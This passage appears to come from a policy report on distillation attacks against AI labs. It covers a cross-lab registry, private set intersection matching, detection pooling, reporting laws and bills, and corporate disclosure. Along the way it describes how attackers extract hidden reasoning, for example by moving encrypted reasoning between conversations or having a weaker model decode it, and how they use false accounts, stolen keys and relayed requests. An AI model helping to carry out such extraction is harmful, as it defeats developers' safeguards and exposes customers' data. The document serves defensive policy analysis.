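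Entries also go out of date, and cards and addresses do so much sooner than extraction tricks. When a Lantern member removes a signal, the Tech Coalition keeps only its type and the removal date. This protects privacy, but a distillation registry that did the same would lose the history it needs to count campaigns. It could instead delete the cards and addresses and keep each campaign's dates, access route and size.

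### Matching accounts without exchanging customer lists

Suppose that lab A and lab B each have a list of payment cards used by suspicious accounts, and want to know which cards are on both lists without revealing the others. If they compared hashes of the card numbers, either lab could still uncover other cards on the other's list by guessing numbers, hashing each guess and looking for a match. A card number has 16 digits, but the first six identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, so someone who knows the issuer has at most a billion numbers to try. Hashing internet addresses is no safer, because the older and still common type has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and one modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds.

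Mixing a secret key into every hash would stop outsiders from guessing what was hashed. But the labs would need to use the same key for their hashes to match, so any member could still reverse the others' hashes.

Private set intersection avoids this by giving each lab a secret of its own. A common version works as follows:

1. Both labs use the same public formula to turn each card number into a large number h.
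2. Lab A chooses a secret number a, calculates hᵃ for each of its cards and sends the results to B.
3. Lab B chooses a secret number b, raises each of A's results to the power b and returns them in the same order. It also sends A the value hᵇ for each of its own cards, in random order.
4. Lab A raises B's values to the power a and looks for any that match the results B returned.

A card on both lists produces a match because (hᵃ)ᵇ and (hᵇ)ᵃ are equal. At every step, the labs divide by a fixed prime number and keep only the remainder. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, this makes the secrets extremely hard to recover.

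The method also works with small numbers, though they give no protection. Let the prime be 23, and let h be 3, a be 4 and b be 5. Lab A calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. Lab B then raises 12 to the fifth power and gets a remainder of 18. If B goes first, it calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13, and A raises 13 to the fourth power and also gets a remainder of 18.

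Lab A learns which of its cards B also has and the length of B's list. Lab B learns only the length of A's list, unless A tells it about the matches. Lab A can't test guesses against B's values on its own computers, because it doesn't know b. In 2019 Google released free software for a related method that reveals only how many items match and the sum of numbers attached to the matching items. Labs could use a similar method to add up the suspicious accounts linked to the cards on both lists.

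Private matching still allows some cheating. Lab A could add guessed card numbers to its list, and each match would confirm that another lab had listed that card. A member that was secretly distilling a competitor could enter its own cards to find out whether anyone had noticed them. The operator could limit list length and require members to keep records of what they enter, but neither measure would catch a member that checked only a few cards.

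The method also finds only exact matches, so it would miss a distiller who used a new card and address with every company. Prompts are especially hard to match because changing one word changes the whole hash. CNAS wants to match "similar" hashes too, which requires a different technique. Companies could split each prompt into overlapping runs of eight words, hash every run and count how many match. This might detect the fixed instruction in Alibaba's requests even if the rest of the text varied. It would do little against labs that relay their own customers' varied requests.

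### What pooling adds

Suppose a campaign targets three labs and each has a 30 percent chance of finding it. If those chances are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.7³, or 34 percent, so at least one finds it 66 percent of the time. Sharing detections would raise each lab's chance of knowing about the campaign from 30 to 66 percent, though it wouldn't change the chance that at least one lab finds it.

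A lab that receives a warning still has to find the campaign's accounts in its own traffic. If it succeeds four times out of five, each lab's chance of finding the campaign rises from 30 to 59 percent. The gain is smaller if the labs tend to miss the same campaigns.

| How the labs' detection is related | Each lab alone | At least one lab | Each lab after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 66% | 59% |
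| Half of campaigns are easy (60% for each lab) and half are invisible to all | 30% | 47% | 43% |
| All three labs catch and miss the same campaigns | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The real situation is probably closer to the middle row than the top one. Relayed customer requests are hard for any lab to recognize, no matter who built its detectors, and warnings can't help with a campaign that no lab has found.

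Pooling weaker evidence might reveal campaigns that no lab would investigate alone. In the earlier example, a distiller opened 40 accounts with each of three labs, and none investigated because each required a group of at least 100 accounts. With a registry, each lab would file its group of 40 and the features its accounts share. A match would produce a pooled group of 120, large enough for the labs to open a case. If every account has its own card, the labs would have to match the range of card numbers and something else, such as the signup date, because thousands of ordinary people may have cards in the same range.

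Pooling would also flag more innocent groups. A consulting firm with 40 employee accounts at each of three labs would reach 120 as well. If pooling flags 10 campaigns and 90 such firms, only a tenth of the new cases will be real. This is tolerable if a case only prompts a closer look, but the labs would need to test a pooled threshold before using it to close accounts.

Zhipu's campaign to distill hacking skills is the clearest published example of evidence split between two labs. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers used public data on software vulnerabilities to write hacking challenges for another American lab's model to solve. That lab would have seen someone working through hacking exercises, as security students do, while Anthropic would mostly have seen requests for grading.

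If Zhipu pasted the solutions into its grading requests word for word, the same long passages would appear in the other lab's record of its model's answers and in Anthropic's record of the prompts sent to Claude. Hashes of those passages could link the two sets of accounts even if they shared no card or address.

In this case, though, the labs didn't need a registry, because Anthropic had already worked out that Zhipu was targeting the other lab and could have told that lab directly. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the dating apps with the other AI labs involved. It doesn't say whether it did the same for Zhipu, only that it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate. A registry would be more useful when neither lab could see an operator's whole plan so clearly.

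### What sharing achieved in other industries

The best measurement of what companies lose by not sharing comes from phishing. Banks hire take-down firms to remove fake websites that steal customers' passwords. In 2008, Richard Clayton and Tyler Moore compared two firms' lists of these sites, which the firms didn't share with each other. Moore told Harvard Magazine (*Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*) that the firm responsible for protecting a bank didn't know about more than a third of the pages impersonating that bank.

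Clayton and Moore (2008) reported in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”* that phishing pages on free hosting services lasted 4.3 hours on average when the bank's side knew about them and 115 hours when it didn't.

| | Firm A's banks | Firm B's banks |
|---|---|---|
| At risk without sharing | $276 million | $32 million |
| At risk if the firms had shared | $113 million | $28.5 million |
| Reduction | 59% | 11% |

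In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Clayton estimated that not sharing cost $326 million a year, exactly twice the six-month figure for firm A. These amounts come from a model Clayton calls "rough and ready", not from measurements of actual thefts. They still show why firm B had little reason to cooperate, since about 98 percent of the benefit would have gone to its competitor's clients. The AI company with the best detectors would be in a similar position.

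Eric Olson, a vice president at the security firm Cyveillance, replied under Clayton's post that forcing the best firms to give away expensive data would drive them out of the business. Clayton and Moore had a partial answer, which was that firms could form a club that shared data among its members and excluded newcomers who contributed nothing. The banks, which paid the bills, could insist on it. Moore later said he had tried without success to persuade the firms to share.

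No group of customers pays every AI company to stop distillation, so nobody can insist on cooperation as the banks could. But AI companies suffer the losses themselves, which gives them a more direct reason to cooperate than the take-down firms had. Phishing is also an easier problem. Anyone can open a fake bank page and confirm that it is fake, while the evidence of distillation is in private logs. Removing the page also ends that fraud, but a blocked distiller keeps the answers it has already collected.

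Information sharing among banks under section 314(b) shows that thousands of competitors will join a legally protected scheme. FinCEN counted more than 7,000 participating institutions at the end of 2020, including 4,279 banks and credit unions. According to National Law Review, they may share information for three purposes: to identify possible money laundering or terrorist financing, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, and to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. Institutions must keep the information secure and can't share suspicious activity reports they have filed with the government.

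The participation figures don't show how much crime the program stopped. The law also requires banks, unlike AI companies, to check their customers' identities and report suspicious activity, so two banks discussing a customer usually have a verified name to start from. Much of this sharing also starts with one institution sending a request to another, so the bank that asks already has some idea whom to ask. A lab that sees 40 suspicious accounts may not know that the same operator also uses other labs' models.

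Lantern is closer to a distillation registry because its members look for people who move between online services, often under false names. In a 2024 trial, one platform sent another a list of confirmed offenders' usernames, and the recipient took action against 73.5 percent of them after its own investigation. But sharing more signals overall has not led to more reported action against accounts.

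| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals with account details | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Accounts that recipients acted against | 102,082 | At least 31,504 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |

Most of Lantern's 2025 signals were web addresses and hashes of images and videos. Signals with account details, the kind most useful against distillers, fell by 87 percent, and the number of accounts that recipients acted against fell by 69 percent. The first drop may not have caused the second, since companies report results voluntarily and the Tech Coalition also points to changing patterns of abuse. Still, the number of entries is a poor measure of a registry's success. Only 15 of Lantern's 31 members shared any signals in 2025, up from 8 the year before, so about half benefited from the others' work without contributing signals.

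Lantern's task is easier than that of a distillation registry. Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, and Lantern's members don't compete over them, whereas distillation may break only a contract between rivals. Some offenders in the username trial also advertised where to contact them because they needed other people to find them, while a distiller has no reason to keep a recognizable username.

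The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a public registry that gives each known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. MITRE, a nonprofit, has run it since 1999, and it grows by tens of thousands of flaws a year. Outsiders can usually reproduce a software flaw, which stays in the product until somebody fixes it, but they can't reproduce a distillation campaign, which changes as soon as its operator suspects that someone has noticed. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that adapting existing reporting processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability or how to treat intellectual property.

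That argument doesn't seem to hold for one part of a distillation registry. The trick that Moonshot and DeepSeek used to recover hidden reasoning resembles a software flaw, because other developers can test whether it works on their models and block it. A numbered list of such tricks could work much like CVE, as long as only developers could read it until they had fixed their models.

### Objections and replies

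Distillers could learn from a leaked registry which of their habits had exposed them. Lantern restricts access to dedicated staff and requires two-factor login. A distillation registry could do the same and also leave out the detection rules, so that a leak would reveal that a card was under suspicion but not why. This would only delay distillers, because an operator whose accounts at three labs all close on the same afternoon can work out that the labs are sharing information, and can guess the reason for the closures from what the accounts had in common. Members could make this harder by closing accounts at different times, but the distiller would collect more answers in the meantime.

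False entries worry critics of Lantern too. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed the program for the Tech Coalition, warned in its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment* that some smaller companies may be unable to review every signal by hand before acting on it. BSR also noted that if several companies close someone's accounts because of one unfounded signal, that person must appeal to each one separately. A distillation registry could offer a single appeal to all members, but customers can't use it unless someone tells them that a shared entry contributed to the decision against them.

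Requiring members to find their own evidence would prevent many of these mistakes. If a lab wrongly lists 100 customers and another lab's independent check clears 99 of them, only one loses a second account. Sharing can also help clear people. FinCEN notes that a bank sometimes learns enough from another institution to decide that activity that first looked suspicious doesn't need reporting. A lab could likewise learn from a competitor that 40 accounts paid for with one card belong to a known consulting firm.

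The antitrust worry is that established companies could use a registry as a blacklist. To guard against this, an entry could require evidence of deception, such as a false identity, a stolen card or a new account opened to get around a ban. An American startup that paid under its own name would then stay off the list, even if it broke the rules by training a competing model. Each member could also make its own decisions about accounts. This would fit what the Frontier Model Forum's members have been willing to discuss so far. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole said they had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation but not about how to counter it.

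A bill introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides would give companies a defense in court if they shared information in good faith to stop distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. According to a summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), boycotts would remain illegal and companies would have to prove that they qualified for the defense. An entry about a distiller in Toronto would presumably fall outside the bill, so the registry might need separate rules for it. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the Just Security article, advised the sponsors on the bill.

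Somebody could also deliberately plant false evidence in the registry. A distiller might route requests through an innocent company's network so that the company's addresses end up in an entry. Legitimate customers are already implicated by accident, because the proxy services use access keys stolen from them. An entry could therefore mark a key or address as possibly stolen, and a lab should then warn the owner before it bans anyone. The registry could also require two unrelated kinds of evidence, such as payment and timing, and record which member filed each entry so that others could give less weight to a member that was often wrong. A careful attacker could still fake both kinds of evidence, but it would take more effort.

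Resold transcripts are the hardest gap for a registry to close. Matching could not connect SenseTime to the people whose conversations with Claude it bought. A registry could still list the companies that log and sell conversations, but a lab could add a buyer only if it learned of the purchase some other way.

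## Public disclosure and reporting rules

Companies could use a registry to warn each other without informing the public. None of the main laws on AI incidents and cybersecurity clearly requires a company to report a distillation campaign, even to a regulator. Legislators were mostly thinking of physical harm, break-ins and the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A distiller collects answers that the company's own servers send out, without copying the model itself.

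### What existing law requires

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery. Stealing or tampering with model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. The summary also lists harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model resulting in death or injury.

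A distillation campaign on its own is none of these. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes "theft by false pretense", but only when a model commits it, so it doesn't cover people who open accounts with stolen cards. The definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A company might estimate its losses from distillation at more than $1 billion, but according to a California Assembly committee analysis, a fall in the value of its shares doesn't count as property damage.

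The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It gave developers 72 hours to report certain incidents, including "unauthorized use" of a model, that showed an increased risk of critical harm. A campaign to copy Claude's hacking skills might have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, so the June wording is a poor guide to what developers must report now.

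The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice for general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights. A distillation campaign that used only paid accounts under false names would be unlikely to count as a breach. A campaign that used access keys stolen from customers might count, although the thief may have broken into the customers' systems rather than the model owner's.

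Two American rules cover cyber incidents in general. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is meant to require operators of essential services to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires listed companies to tell investors about an incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Both rules depend on whether somebody compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems.

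Ordinary answers meet that test poorly, because the company chose to send them, even if the customer lied about who they were. Hidden reasoning meets it better, because OpenAI encrypts it to keep customers from reading it. OpenAI says the operators of the July campaign did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations, any of which would have looked much more like a reportable breach. But Tom's Hardware reports that one of OpenAI's fixes closed a pathway that let someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. If a distiller used that pathway on a real customer's data, it would be much harder to argue that no breach took place.

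| Rule | What a company must report | Does distillation through false accounts count? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm, or incidents that show an increased risk of it, including unauthorized use | Possibly, but the legislature later agreed to narrow the act |
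| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm; serious cybersecurity breaches | Probably not, unless it involves a breach |
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | Probably not; extracting hidden reasoning is the most arguable case |
| SEC rule | Material cyber incidents at listed companies | Only if it compromises information and matters to investors |

An event must be large to be material to a large company. Google's one disclosed case, of just over 100,000 prompts, could hardly matter to investors in its parent company, Alphabet. A company about to sell shares to the public must describe its main risks in a prospectus, but it can describe distillation as a general risk without reporting any specific campaign.

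Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people in the sessions that Chinese labs fed to Claude. It considers the practice likely inconsistent with privacy laws and doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about it. Privacy law might entitle some of the people whose data was shared to be told, but that duty would fall mainly on the labs that passed on the data.

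### Bills before Congress

Several bills before Congress concern distillation or AI incidents. One would require the government to publish a list of distillers, but none clearly requires companies to report distillation campaigns.

The list comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. As introduced in April, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The distiller must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that forbid training on the outputs. The bill would apply to any foreign distiller of an American-owned model, including a Canadian company, but not to companies in the United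 States.

The bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify who had carried out distillation attacks and, "to the extent possible", how many attempts there had been in the previous two calendar years. The department would also have to assess the strengths and weaknesses of different detection methods. This would produce the first official count, but it would include only attempts that somebody noticed. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the bill doesn't specify whether 5,000 accounts run by one lab count as one attack or many.

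Under the bill, a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" would name those responsible for attacks in the past year. Officials could infer a distiller's purpose from the volume and timing of requests, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. A busy transfer station could show the first two signs even if none of its customers were labs. As introduced, the bill gives a listed company no procedure for contesting its entry. Officials also could not publish a model owner's confidential information without the owner's permission, so readers might see very little evidence for a listing.

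The bill also sets no minimum size for a campaign, so a foreign university that broke the rules to collect a few thousand answers could in principle be listed alongside Alibaba. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough to stop large campaigns, but wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

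*US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, an April Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says the bill would prompt officials to consider putting offenders on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List. It also describes a House China committee report that recommends referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The administration can already use the Entity List. Uren cites a June Reuters report that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to be added, but the administration held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. A new law could require officials to vote on a listing, but the concern about relations with Beijing would remain.

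The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft dated June, would require developers of models that the Commerce Department considers risky to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had occurred. These events include the theft of weights but not the collection of a model's answers. A lawyer might argue that the draft's definition of weights covers distillation, because it includes "other internal artifacts" sufficient to substantially reproduce a model. Millions of stolen reasoning traces come closer to meeting that definition than ordinary answers do, but they would still have to be sufficient, and a student model trained on them also needs its own earlier training. A clearer route is a clause that lets the department add further categories of reportable events by rule.

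Even then, the public might learn little, because freedom of information laws would not apply to the reports. Each report would have to include the date of discovery and any suspected culprit, and congressional leaders would hear about it within 30 days. Nobody could use the report itself as evidence against the developer in court, but developers who broke the rules could face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

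The AI Cyber Defense Act, the October bill that would have NIST write guidance, would neither require reporting nor create a list. Johnson reports that the guidance would be voluntary and cover attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack. That definition may be the most useful part. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a November opinion piece supporting the House bill, describes distillation itself as something companies do with false accounts. A law based on that description would treat a small model that a company distilled from its own larger one as the product of fraud.

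### What the companies choose to publish

In April, Toner told the Senate that Anthropic's February account was the most detailed from the three leading companies. That account and the later disclosures still left out much of what an outsider would need to judge how well Anthropic detects campaigns.

| | Google, February | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
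| When the activity began | Not given | Not given | A month or a number of days, for most labs | First week of July |
| When the company detected it | "In real time", with no date | Not given; MiniMax was still active | Not given | Unclear |
| How the company first noticed it | Not explained | General signs only | General methods only | Not clearly explained |
| Evidence for attribution | Names nobody | Types of evidence, such as matching addresses | Mostly descriptions of what each lab did | None |
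| Share of attempts that succeeded | Not given | Not given | Not given; most of one lab's 12,000 trial requests failed | Not given |

None of the four gives the campaign's share of the company's traffic or mentions a campaign that the company found late. OpenAI comes closest to admitting a weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI still had to extend its protections to models that partners host and add checks on the data its models pass to other tools.

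Other figures are hard to interpret because the total number of requests to Claude is missing. At its peak, Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day. That would be about 1 percent of the traffic if Claude handled 300 million requests a day, and 0.1 percent if it handled 3 billion. In October, Anthropic put its false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that is a share of all legitimate requests, Anthropic could be wrongly flagging up to about 300,000 requests a day at the lower volume and 3 million at the higher one, which is about as many as Alibaba sent at its peak.

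Companies also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says its September report covers the "most notable and novel" activity it found and that the cases aren't typical. Their average size or length therefore can't be assumed to hold for campaigns in general. An unremarkable campaign that used familiar methods might never appear in such a report.

OpenAI's September post makes one claim about a technique, moving encrypted reasoning between conversations, and another about who used it. Readers can check the claim about the technique against outside evidence. In early July, independent researchers tried a similar technique on several companies' models. They gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The same attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. These findings are good evidence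 that this kind of attack was possible, but they don't show who used it in July.

OpenAI published no evidence for the claim about Moonshot and gave Johnson none on request. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI matched a staff member's name to a payment, noticed a similar style of prompt or relied on a tip. Moonshot can't respond to specific evidence either, because it hasn't seen any.

### A minimum disclosure

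Companies could publish much more without revealing how their detectors work if they reported totals and left out payment cards, addresses and prompts. A report every six months might contain the following.

| Item | What the company would publish |
|---|---|
| Campaigns found | Totals for those it named, those it attributed but didn't name, and those it couldn't attribute |
| Time to detection | How many it found within a week, a month, six months, and later |
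| First sign | How many came from its own detectors, searches of old logs, and outside tips |
| Size | Exchanges attempted and exchanges that succeeded, with the counting rule |
| Traffic | Share of all requests, and the share of traffic that it can't examine |
| Tested recall | How many planted campaigns it ran and how many it found |
| Corrections | Changes to earlier counts, and attributions it has withdrawn |

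The number of unattributed cases and tested recall (the share of test campaigns a company detects) matter most for judging what it misses. Two companies that each name three distillers would look equally good today, but these figures could show whether one misses more than the other.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns it names | 3 | 3 |
| Campaigns it found but couldn't attribute | 2 | 27 |
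| Planted campaigns it found | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Tested recall | 80% | 30% |
| Estimated total (campaigns found ÷ recall) | About 6 | 100 |
| Estimated number missed | About 1 | 70 |

Like any estimates based on planted campaigns, these are rough, but they would change how an outsider reads a short list of culprits.

Anthropic could publish a total for suspected distillation campaigns and describe only a few in detail, as it did for biology research in its September report. For that section, it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and reported about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. California also plans to publish anonymized totals of the critical safety incidents that developers report, so a regulator could compile the distillation totals if companies didn't trust each other to count honestly.

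Tested recall is harder to publish safely. If a company announced that it had detected nine of ten crude test campaigns but none of the ten that relayed real customers' requests, distillers would know to use the second method. A single overall figure would hide this weakness but tell readers much less. The company could instead give the breakdown to an outside auditor, who would publish only whether recall had improved and whether the tests were realistic. The auditor would release the full results once the company had dealt with the weakness.

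An auditor could also help with attribution. OpenAI might show its evidence against Moonshot to an auditor bound by confidentiality, who would then publish a judgment on whether it established that the people involved were employed by Moonshot, directed by it, or neither. Moonshot should have a chance to reply to the substance of the accusation before publication. This would be slower than a blog post, and readers would still have to trust the auditor, but unlike OpenAI, the auditor wouldn't be competing with Moonshot for customers.

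### Why companies publish, and why they keep quiet

Anthropic says it publishes so that other developers can recognize the same patterns and governments can see how threats develop. Public warnings reach companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, including foreign ones. But publication must serve other purposes too, because companies can warn each other privately. OpenAI says it shared its July findings with the forum and through government channels, and OKdiario adds that OpenAI passes technical indicators to other model providers once it has confirmed a violation.

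One purpose of these disclosures is to influence policy. According to Uren, Anthropic told lawmakers in a June letter about Alibaba that distillation attacks turned American investment into a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" and would help the Chinese military. Anthropic asked the government to penalize Chinese labs and pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York and answers to American regulators. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has urged Congress to pass legislation and strengthen export controls. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* notes that OpenAI's February memo on DeepSeek also highlighted China's construction of power plants and ChatGPT's growth of about 10 percent a month.

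This gives companies a reason to choose the largest available count, describe attempts as successes and emphasize foreign culprits. It doesn't make the accusations false, since a company that really had lost valuable data to a competitor would also ask for help. All eight companies named so far are Chinese, although Google has described attempts from around the world. Anthropic's examples of relayed customer data involve Chinese police, a user it links to the Chinese military and a Russian defense agency. These cases are striking, and they are also the most likely to interest a congressional committee.

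Publicity can also hurt the company that reports a campaign. *Distilling the arguments down*, a newsletter post on AI and copyright, describes how critics mocked OpenAI's first complaints about DeepSeek in early 2025, pointing out that OpenAI had trained on other people's work without permission. By this account, the companies quickly stopped complaining in public. Investors had also begun to worry that no lab could protect its models' capabilities from copying. A company that reports a huge campaign today may get sympathy in Washington but also face awkward questions from its shareholders.

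The most defensible reason for silence, at least for a while, is to keep methods secret. If OpenAI had explained the July technique before its fixes were in place, it would have helped other distillers. That doesn't justify withholding the number of unattributed campaigns indefinitely, since a distiller could do very little with a total.

A legal duty to report could correct some of this selectivity, but a badly designed one could make detection worse. If the duty began only when a company knew about a campaign, as in the AI Incident Reporting Act, the company with the best investigators would have the most to report and get the most bad publicity, while a company that barely looked could truthfully report nothing. Requiring every large developer to run planted campaigns and report the results would reduce the advantage of not looking, because a company that didn't look would score poorly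 whether or not it had found a real distiller.
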